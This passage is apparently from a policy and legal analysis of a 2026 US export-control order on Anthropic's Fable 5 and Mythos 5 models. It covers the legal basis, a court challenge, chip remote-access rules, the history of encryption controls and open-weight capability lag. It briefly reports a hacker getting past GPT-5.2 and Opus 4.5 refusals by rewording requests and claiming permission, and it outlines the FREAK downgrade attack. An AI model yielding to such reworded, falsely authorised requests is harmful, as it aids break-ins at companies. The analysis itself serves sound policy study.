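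Britain also failed to get an exemption. Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), a blog's repost of a New York Post story, says that Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for one for British people and companies. An American official told the Post that exempting any country, even a close ally, would be "completely illogical". Refusing allies makes sense if the worry is that someone will pass the model on, since a spy could do that from Britain too. But export licensing usually treats allies more generously.

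Politicians in several countries drew the same lesson. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had always known about this dependence but had "never really felt" it. The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to move sensitive national security data to European systems over time while businesses keep using American ones. But Europe did not immediately break with the United States. In late June, with the controls still partly in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI.

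OpenAI had the most to gain among rival firms. The order did not cover GPT-5.5, although *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus, notes that it had completed the same 32-step simulated attack as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, fewer than Mythos Preview, so the order did remove something that customers could not fully replace. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market matched Mythos, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government first.

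OpenAI's advantage was brief. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned to the listed organisations, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Chinese developers faced no such request. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, feared that the order would put customers off American suppliers and let Chinese companies capture the market. Eighteen days was too short for many businesses to change supplier, but a company choosing a supplier in July had a new reason to keep a second model ready.

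### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for a reply by 26 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) gives the full text.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the nearest thing to a public answer on 14 July, when he testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. S&P Global (2026) and Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, report his testimony. The table groups the twelve questions by subject.

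| What the members asked | What officials have said in public |
|---|---|
| **Which legal powers did the department use?** | Lutnick cited a power over emerging technologies and a rule on foreign military intelligence |
| **Did it consult other agencies and notify the public as the law requires?** | Kessler said there was no interagency review and that the order did not need one |
| **What showed a military intelligence risk, and who did the technical work?** | Kessler said the government had evaluated the risks, and named CAISI as the body that does such assessments |
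| **Do other models, including open-weight ones, have the same capability, and has the department tested them all to the same standard?** | An unnamed official said no other model reached Mythos's level, but gave no test results |
| **When did officials first raise their concerns, and did they give the developer the facts and a chance to fix the problem?** | Officials say they asked Anthropic to act before the order, and Anthropic's side says it got no details |
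| **What are the criteria and timetable for lifting the order or granting a licence, and who decides?** | Lutnick lifted the order after Anthropic's commitments but set no general criteria |
| **Will other developers get similar letters, or will there be a public rule?** | Kessler thought that public, industry-wide rules were "going to happen" |

Kessler only partly answered the members' question about consultation. He described how the bureau normally issues letters of this kind, but they had asked about a separate procedure in the 2018 export law for identifying emerging technologies. On the evidence for the order, he denied that it was based on a phone call and pointed to CAISI's role in assessing models, but Anthropic says CAISI thought highly of the original safeguards. Both accounts could be true if the officials were mainly concerned about who would receive Mythos 5, but they have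 not said so or published the evaluation.

Kessler also told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June executive order, though the order describes that path as voluntary. He had expected public rules, but officials finished a review framework within weeks of the hearing and kept it private.

### One company for 18 days

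Lutnick's first letter imposed a licence requirement, but the episode hardly tested licensing. Anthropic got its models back because Lutnick changed the requirement and then withdrew it, apparently without the department having to decide any customer's licence application. The episode therefore doesn't show how long a hospital in Brazil would wait for a decision, or how well officials would distinguish it from a front company.

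It is also unclear whether the order made anyone safer. There is no public evidence that it stopped an attack, or that a defender suffered one because it lacked Fable 5. A state service that wanted Mythos 5 could have waited three weeks or used something else. A year-long restriction would hinder attackers more, but it would also give rivals time to catch up and customers time to leave.

Anthropic was also an unusual test case. It hosted its own models, obeyed within hours and had staff who could build a new classifier in two weeks. A smaller developer might have needed months and might not have had the money to wait. But Anthropic was quarrelling with the administration, and a company on better terms with officials might have settled the matter by phone on the Friday afternoon.

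## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

The June order applied export law to models that stayed on computers Anthropic controlled. When a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a contract, only the question and answer travel, while the model's weights stay on the server. If that exchange is an export, the Commerce Department can already require a licence for a foreigner's use of almost any American model. Otherwise, the department can control copies of a model but not the hosted service, and Anthropic's foreign customers never needed a licence.

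No court appears to have ruled on whether using a hosted model counts as an export, because Anthropic obeyed the order and the department withdrew it 18 days later. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws on technology transfers to cover the "mere usage" of a model.

### The government's reading

The department did not publish its first letter, but Mayer Brown names the two legal powers it cited. For the letter to be lawful, the government needs an argument like this:

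1. The model is an item that the export regulations cover, most likely as "technology".
2. Letting a foreign national use the model remotely releases that item to them. This is an export or, inside the United States, a deemed export.
3. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
4. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows the department to require a licence for specific transfers if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will get the item.

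The department needs only one of the two powers, but with either one it has to be right about both the item and the access.

Lutnick's second letter, which restored Mythos 5 to selected organisations, used the same reading. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the letter as lifting the licence requirement for transfers of the model, "including deemed exports and reexports". Reddie objects that only access to a capability crosses the border, since the user never possesses the technology.

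### Whether a model is technology

The 2018 act defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a product, software or other technology. The drawings for a jet engine fit this definition, because a manufacturer needs them to build the engine. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick's letter did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. Exploits are a poor candidate for such an item, since people wrote them for decades without AI. The regulations list "models" as a form of technology, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so its drafters were almost certainly not thinking of language models.

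A customer who uses Mythos 5 as a hosted service never receives its weights. The government could argue that the weights are information necessary for using the model, because nobody can run it without them. The Commerce Department classified weights as technology in January 2025, in the AI Diffusion Rule. This argument is reasonable, but it applies to the weights rather than to what the customer receives.

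### Whether remote use releases the model

The Commerce Department's own advice is the biggest obstacle to treating the use of a hosted model as an export. In a letter to a company that asked about cloud computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) wrote that the regulations do not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It added that the provider did not have to ask about users' nationality, a check that Anthropic could not carry out in June 2026.

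The Bureau of Industry and Security's second opinion, from 2011, concerned cloud companies' foreign IT staff. Its third, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), deals with programs that customers run in the cloud without downloading them. The bureau found no export of software, even when the user was a foreign government agency and the program was a restricted encryption product. DeButts (2014), a lawyer, thought this completed the bureau's guidance for companies that sell software as an online service. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

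The government's reply to this is stronger than its critics usually acknowledge. In the 2009 case, the customer brought its own data, and the provider couldn't see what the customer's program did. Anthropic supplies a system that contributes expertise, which makes it more like a consultant than a rented computer. The 2014 opinion also includes the caveat that "there may be export of technology in this context". Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* points out that people use hosted software exactly as they would use a downloaded copy. Someone worried about hacking would care more about what the user can do with the software than where it is stored.

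The opinions are also only letters about particular facts, and the 2009 letter warns that different facts may lead to different obligations. The bureau can change its position, although a court would probably expect it to explain a change after 17 years.

But this reply supports requiring a licence only for certain answers, whereas Lutnick's June order required one for any use. If Mythos 5 explains an unpublished method for building spyware, the explanation crosses the border and may well be controlled know-how, but the comments on the Toronto lawyer's contract are not.

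Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the bureau regulate remote access to items its regulations cover. The House has passed it, but it does not appear to have become law. Mayer Brown argues that Congress would not need the bill if the bureau already had this power. The bill is modest evidence that the bureau lacks the power, because courts usually give little weight to unenacted bills, and legislators sometimes write a bill just to remove doubt.

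### The power over emerging technologies

Section 4817 requires the president to set up an interagency process to identify emerging technologies. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed each technology and whether a control would work, and the process must include public notice and comment. The Commerce Department then controls the technologies identified. Officials skipped the interagency review in June, and Kessler, the bureau's head, says the order did not need one.

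The text gives Kessler some support, since it allows interim controls, such as telling a person that they need a licence. A control that had to wait for months of comments would be of little use in an emergency. In November 2018, the department also asked for comments on a list of fields, including AI, that might contain emerging technologies.

Even so, the power to impose interim controls applies to technologies the agencies have identified, and naming the whole field of AI in 2018 does not identify the hacking capabilities of two models in 2026. The skipped step might also have changed the decision, because officials would have had to consider what was available abroad. In Anthropic's tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers.

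### The rule on military intelligence

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person. The department usually sends such letters about particular customers who may be involved in weapons programmes, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), which calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

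The rule covers diversion as well as direct sales, which helps the government. A Chinese intelligence service could use an account registered in Britain or buy access from a reseller. A list of hostile countries gives little protection if any foreign customer might pass the model on.

But Americans can resell logins too. Two weeks later, Lutnick also cleared the foreign employees of more than 100 organisations, so officials evidently could distinguish between foreigners. The rule would probably support a licence requirement for suspected resellers, and perhaps for a foreign partner with worrying links. The rule is much harder to apply to Canadian programmers at a company that makes software for lawyers.

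### Free speech

The constitutional objection would remain even if the department had all the statutory power it claimed. People ask a model questions in words and get words back, and American courts rarely let officials require a licence to speak or publish. In the 1990s, some courts treated source code as speech in disputes over encryption exports.

The government would say that it restricted a tool because of what the tool can do, regardless of its users' opinions. It could add that the Supreme Court has denied First Amendment rights to foreign organisations operating abroad. That would not resolve claims by Americans who want to use the model with foreign colleagues, or by foreigners who live in the United States. Courts have also not settled whether a model's answer is anyone's speech. The First Amendment objection is strongest against the order's breadth, because the order was prompted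 by fears about hacking but also stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 to write a novel.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

One customer, Legion LegalTech, took these questions to court. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it asked the federal court in Washington to overturn the order. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also planned to seek an injunction and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The government could respond that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 remained available.

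There seems to be no public ruling in the case, and it is unclear whether Legion is still pursuing it. Lutnick withdrew the last controls a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Courts sometimes continue with a case when the government could repeat what it did, and Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement, so Legion has a reasonable argument. But a judge might prefer to wait for a live dispute.

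The 2018 act also makes it harder for Legion to overturn the order, because it exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion would have to show that the department clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, so the order could survive in court even if the legal argument for it is weak.

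### The November rule on remote access to chips

On 15 November 2026, the department announced a rule on a related problem, which is that Chinese companies that cannot buy the most advanced American chips can rent them in data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to have a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

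Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of chip power. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it, a small number for a large AI data centre. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements.

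The department relied on the 2018 act for its legal basis and also cited it for skipping advance notice and comment, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The bureau calls the control a "logical extension" of the licence it already required to sell chips to the same companies.

Most of this reasoning does not apply to using a model. The licence applies to a chip, a physical object sent abroad, and remote access is the use that triggers the requirement, so the bureau doesn't have to claim that renting out a chip exports it. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's older position on remote access without entirely overturning it. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia or uses a model hosted there still seems to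 be outside the rule.

One provision gives the government a stronger basis for controlling hosted models. If a data centre in Malaysia starts serving a Chinese company after its chips arrive, the operator may need a licence for the change of use, even though the chips stay where they are. The government could try to extend this requirement to model weights on servers abroad, because a copy would already have left the United States. Applying it to a model hosted only in the United States would be much harder.

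### Three cases

The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, the control list's only entry for model weights. The table shows how the remaining rules apply to an American developer with a closed model as capable as Mythos 5, assuming the developer has received no letter and the foreign person is not someone the rules bar.

| Case | Is it an export? | Licence needed in early December 2026? |
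|---|---|---|
| **Hospital in Brazil gets a copy of the weights** | Yes | Probably not |
| **Indian engineer on a work visa reads the weights in California** | Probably, as a deemed export | Probably not |
| **Hospital in Brazil uses the hosted model** | No under the advisory opinions, yes under the June letters | No |

Sending a copy of the weights abroad is the clearest kind of export and also the riskiest, but the department has just removed the entry written for it.

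Whether the engineer's access is a deemed export depends on what they open. Unpublished training code is source code, so showing it to a foreign national is a deemed export. Weights are less certain, because a person learns very little from looking at billions of numbers but could copy the file if they had access to it. The 2011 opinion found that cloud providers with foreign IT staff are not "deemed exporters", as Nixon Peabody (2011) explains. It is of limited help here because it dealt with customers' data, whereas the developer owns the weights. If the engineer only types questions into the finished model, they are in much the same position as the hospital that uses the service.

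Treating the use of a hosted model as an export would affect many companies besides AI developers. Greenberg Traurig warns that such a rule could cover indirect use, such as when a coding tool automatically sends an employee's work to a restricted model. An American bank with foreign programmers could then need a licence for software without knowing that it used the model.

### Firmer legal grounds

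The department could act against foreign military intelligence without calling access an export. In its 2009 opinion, it noted that Americans may not knowingly provide even an unregulated cloud service if it directly helps certain missile programmes, or chemical or biological weapons. Since 2021, the regulations have similarly limited Americans' support for military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials who suspected an Anthropic customer could use that rule to stop the company from serving it. This would address the danger Lutnick named without restricting Legion's programmers, but officials would need to know who the customer was.

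Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could control the models themselves through 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet on the main list. The bureau used it in January 2020 for AI software that analyses satellite images. It would have to publish a description of the models it meant to control, so every developer could see whether its own model qualified. That would largely settle whether a model is a controlled item, but not whether using it remotely counts as an export.

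The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau power over remote access, but only to items that the regulations already cover, so the government would need both the act and a list entry to control the use of a hosted model. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* notes that the older idea of an export is a poor fit when a customer in Brazil can instantly use software hosted in Germany.

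None of these changes would let officials keep a model from Americans, which would require a law on releasing models, such as the MONITOR Act. Until Congress passes such a law, the department can send another letter like the one in June, and the company that receives it will have to decide within hours whether to obey or risk prosecution.

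## Whether a restriction lasts when similar tools appear elsewhere

A restriction on a model protects people only until attackers can get an equal capability elsewhere. Critics of access controls think this usually happens so soon that the restriction mainly burdens honest users. Supporters reply that a delay of months or years can be worth having. Both sides can find support in the history of US export restrictions on strong encryption, which were in force while foreign substitutes multiplied.

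### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies. US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence from the State Department to sell it abroad. By the early 1990s, banks and ordinary computer users wanted encryption too.

In 1992, the software industry and the government agreed on quick approval for mass-market products with weak keys. The key that scrambles the message could be at most 40 bits long, which gives about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Each extra bit doubles the number an attacker may have to try, so the 128-bit keys sold to Americans were far stronger. RSA, a method that browsers and servers use to agree on a key, had a separate limit of 512 bits. An attacker breaks RSA by factoring a large number, so the two lengths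 aren't comparable.

Netscape sold its web browser with strong encryption in the American version and weaker encryption in the export version. In August 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez broke the encryption on one export-grade session in eight days, mostly using idle workstations.

Strong encryption was already available abroad by then. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread overseas online. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, but prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging anyone. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, which could legally leave the country. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program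 from it.

### Bernstein, Junger and the end of most controls

Two academics challenged the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence. A federal judge held that source code is speech, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on it. The court then withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government issued new regulations before the rehearing took place.

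Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged export controls on encryption because he wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. He lost at first, but in April 2000 an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges could consider what the code does when they weigh the government's interest in restricting it. His case ended without a final judgment striking down the controls.

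American companies also put pressure on the government, complaining that they were losing sales while foreign customers could still get the encryption they wanted. A survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in June 1999, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption.

President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996. His executive order stated that exports could harm national security even if comparable foreign products existed. Companies could export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they promised to build systems that let the authorities recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in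 less than three days.

In January 2000, the Commerce Department let companies export mass-market encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a technical review. People could also post encryption source code online if they notified the government.

Some controls remain in License Exception ENC, which lets companies export many encryption products without a licence. Companies can usually classify ordinary products themselves and file an annual report. For more sensitive products, such as large network equipment and code-breaking tools, they must ask the bureau for a classification and wait 30 days. They may still need a licence to sell these to governments outside a list of favoured countries, and exports to embargoed countries don't qualify for the exception.

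### The weak code that stayed behind

The export versions outlived the rules that had required them. Programmers had built a weak "export" mode into the software that secures web traffic, and many servers went on supporting it so that old browsers could connect. In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK that used this mode against modern browsers. It worked like this:

1. An attacker on the same network, for instance in a café, intercepts the browser's request for a secure connection and changes it to ask for the export mode.
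2. A server that still supports the mode replies with a 512-bit RSA key.
3. A bug in the browser makes it accept the weak key, although it never asked for one.
4. The attacker factors the key and can then read or alter the traffic.

By then, factoring a key cost about $100, according to Adrian (2016) in *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography*. Many servers kept using the same weak key until they restarted, so an attacker could pay to factor a key once and use it against many victims.

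Logjam followed two months later. It attacks Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing on a key, and exploits a flaw in the security protocol itself, so it works even if the browser has no bug. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) trace the 512-bit limit to the 1990s export rules. After a week of computing for each of the two most common 512-bit primes (the large numbers on which Diffie-Hellman relies), they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Among the million most popular domains, 92% of the vulnerable sites used one of those two primes.

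| Attack | Servers scanned in March 2015 | Share accepting the weak mode |
|---|---|---|
| **FREAK** | All with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% |
| **FREAK** | All secure web servers | 26.3% |
| **FREAK** | Those at the million most popular domains | 9.6% |
| **Logjam** | Secure sites among the million most popular domains | 8.4% |

The FREAK figures come from daily internet scans by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015). Within a week, the share of servers with trusted certificates that accepted the mode had fallen to 6.5%. A rule meant to help the US government read foreigners' messages had left some of its own websites open to attack, including those of the Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which were still exposed on 10 March.

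These are counts of servers that an attacker could have exploited, not of actual attacks. FREAK also needed a vulnerable browser, and such browsers accounted for about 18% of page loads in an incomplete and biased sample of 1.2 million from the researchers' website. Nobody noticed how dangerous the leftover code was until fifteen years after the liberalisation.

### What the delay was worth

Supporters of the encryption controls can point out that Hoffman's team counted products, not users. Few people installed PGP, which was awkward to use. Most used the encryption that came with their browser or email program, and American companies made the most popular ones. As long as those companies shipped weak encryption abroad, intelligence agencies could read much of the traffic that strong defaults would have hidden. In 1996, a National Research Council committee described delaying the spread of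 strong encryption as a purpose of the controls, and recommended relaxing them gradually without abolishing them.

This is a good argument, and counts of foreign products don't refute it. But it is hard to say how much of the delay the controls caused. In late 2015, almost sixteen years after the main controls ended, only about 40% of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted. The cost of certificates and inertia must explain much of that delay. The controls also left foreign customers less safe. South Korea developed its own cipher in the late 1990s because the encryption in export browsers was too weak for banking, and its banks then depended for years on add-ons for Internet Explorer.

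A state service that wanted the encryption program PGP in 1992 could download it, but a substitute can exist for years before most people use it. The same applies to AI models, so a restriction may still slow a careless criminal long after a determined one has found a way around it.

### How far ahead Mythos was

Judging how long a restriction on a model might last requires knowing how far ahead the model is. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview. The research group combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, into one index and compared the model's score with the trend since early 2025.

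Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics thought the two models were equal, partly because they looked at tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Scores on several older benchmarks were also close to the maximum, which hid the difference.

On that estimate, frontier models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026 if progress had stayed on trend, though the interval runs from July 2026 to well into 2027.

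The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The security company AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

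Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage in searching for flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. If so, restricting Mythos denied a real advantage to people who write exploits, but a much smaller one to people who only search for flaws. That fits the June dispute, in which Anthropic could reproduce the bypass's results with much weaker models.

### How far open-weight models trail

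Attackers can use another closed model in place of Mythos only if its developer lets them. No developer controls who uses an open-weight model of equal skill, so the time open-weight models take to match closed ones is the best measure of how long a restriction can last.

In July 2026, AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by matching each open model to an earlier closed model that performed about as well. It gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and ran them ten times on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack. Other researchers have since produced similar figures.

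| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AISI, short tasks** | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| **AISI, short tasks** | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| **AISI, The Last Ones** | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| **CAISI, cyber tests** | GLM-5.3 | US frontier | About 4 months |

For most of 2025, the lag in AISI's tests had been six to ten months. An earlier study, which 4o4 AI summarises, used a different method and found a broadly similar lag. It estimated how long each task would take a human expert and placed GLM-5 at 5.7 months behind the best closed models.

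The long attack is weaker evidence than the short tasks because it comes from fewer tests, and a model can stall there through poor planning as well as poor hacking. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have overstated the lag slightly.

A few months can still matter when progress is fast. In February, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the leader can complete tasks about a third to just over half as long as the leader's.

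AISI warned in July that its results did not show whether open models would repeat the recent jumps in capability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By the autumn, the open model GLM-5.3 was completing almost as many full exploits on ExploitBench as Mythos Preview, so the restriction had limited access to that skill for about six months.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". Uren cites a lone hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and argues that the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on a private computer. The hosted models' safeguards had done little to stop the hacker. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time the hacker got past the objection by rewording the request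 and claiming to have permission.

Open models may refuse harmful requests even less often. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI.

Uren argues convincingly that restricting the newest models comes too late to affect routine break-ins. The argument is weaker for the most difficult attacks, since Uren accepts that open models still can't run a fully automated campaign on request. A restriction can keep the newest skills scarce for a few months, provided nobody copies or steals the model.

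### Distillation

A rival can shorten the lag through distillation. It sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, without needing the stronger model's weights. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign developers such as DeepSeek do this with its models.

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, weakens any restriction that leaves a model on sale, because customers can help build a substitute. But a rival developer still needs a capable model of its own to train, and that model mostly picks up skills that appear in the answers. If Fable 5's classifiers block a request for an exploit, the rival has no exploit to train on. Safeguards against hackers should therefore make cyber skills harder to copy than, say, a good writing style.

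Because customers can copy a hosted model's abilities by collecting its answers, the government has another argument for treating use of the model from abroad as an export. The argument works best for a customer who sends millions of systematic queries. It is much weaker for a lawyer in Toronto who asks about one contract, since those answers reveal too little to copy the model.

### The fight over Chinese open weights

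The order of 12 June showed that one country can do little about foreign substitutes. Lawfare notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under an open licence the next day. In July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and then published its weights. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that independent tests put Kimi K3 within one generation of the leading American models.

Officials in Washington reportedly considered putting Moonshot on the Entity List, where the Commerce Department put the spyware maker NSO in 2021. They also reportedly considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". According to Tech Policy Press, officials presented possible restrictions as retaliation for alleged distillation. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing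 broad limits on open models.

The companies have commercial reasons to object, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft can sell hosting for them. But their case doesn't depend on those motives. An American ban would stop law-abiding companies from using Kimi K3 while criminals kept their copies. Most governments and universities can't afford to build a frontier model, and according to an article in Just Security, a ban on American open models would likely push them towards Chinese ones.

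*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should develop safer open models of its own. This might improve the tools that honest users choose, but an attacker could still pick the least restricted model available. The Tech Policy Press article argues that a ban would be a terrible idea but that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks before release. That approach is more promising for restricting cyber skills, because a developer can test a model and decide not to publish it.

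The Chinese government could do far more than the US government to slow the release of Chinese model weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. October's draft export catalogue favoured openness, but Beijing could change course if criminals used a Chinese model against Chinese companies.

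### What a state can still control

Once weights are public, a state can still control some of the things that people need in order to use them, which are the chokepoints where Khawam thinks export controls can work. Sharma adds that a ban on downloads might not even be lawful, and that every restriction Congress has passed on Chinese models applies to the government's own systems, contracts and devices. The main options differ in whom they miss:

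| Point of control | What a state can do | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Publication** | Test a new model and delay or forbid its release | Developers in other countries |
| **Advanced chips** | License sales and some rentals | Anyone who needs only a few chips |
| **Hosting companies** | Require checks on customers, or make hosts liable for misuse | Anyone who runs a private copy |
| **Government purchasing** | Keep a model out of official systems | Everyone else |

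Hosting may be the most useful of these against ordinary criminals. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many users rent access from a company that runs the model for them. That company can monitor requests and ban customers, much as Anthropic does. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes failing export controls but accepts that firms providing access are often well placed to act. Moonshot also restricts hosting, for commercial reasons, through Kimi K3's licence, which requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with it.

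Controls on publication face the First Amendment objection that Bernstein raised. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system. Weights look less like speech than source code does, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them. A court following the Junger ruling could also consider what the weights do.

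### Whether restriction moves the risk

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions can make misuse harder to see. If people can't get a capable model legally, some will use smuggled chips, unapproved tools or providers in countries with weak rules. The authorities then can't see activity they might otherwise have been able to audit. Gomes expects this mainly where a government restricts access without offering a supervised alternative, such as subsidised use of a monitored cloud service.

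The evidence on whether restrictions last when similar tools appear elsewhere is suggestive but indirect. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The case shows that people evade controls, but not how much computing power the controls kept from them. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. Those employees were probably trying to save time at work, and an office ban is much easier to ignore than a chip shortage. Nobody has yet studied the question for a broad restriction of open weights.

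Gomes prefers building safeguards into chips to let others verify what the chips are running or to block large unapproved jobs, with an international body overseeing the system. This could eventually help against large-scale misuse, but it wouldn't affect chips already in use, and small models can run on a laptop. Offering a supervised alternative is easier to do now, and OpenAI's subsidised access for vetted defenders already resembles this.

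### Where the comparison with encryption fails

The comparison with encryption works well for published weights, which are as hard to recall as PGP was, but much less well for closed models. A competent programmer in the 1990s could write strong encryption from a published description and run it on a home computer. Training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips, and according to data Gomes cites, roughly three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters is in the United States and about 15% is in China. A government therefore has far more ways to limit who can build a substitute than Clinton's officials had.

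Controlling chips restricts training a model much more than running one, because running an open model is already cheap and the price of any given level of ability tends to fall quickly. Chip controls can therefore delay the first good substitute, but they won't keep it expensive.

A host can also withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did within hours in June, but nobody could withdraw PGP. The host can just as easily remove a bad restriction. If a government made Anthropic offer foreigners a weaker version of Fable 5, the company could delete that version the day the rule ended. The export modes that FREAK exploited survived because they were on millions of servers that other people had to update.

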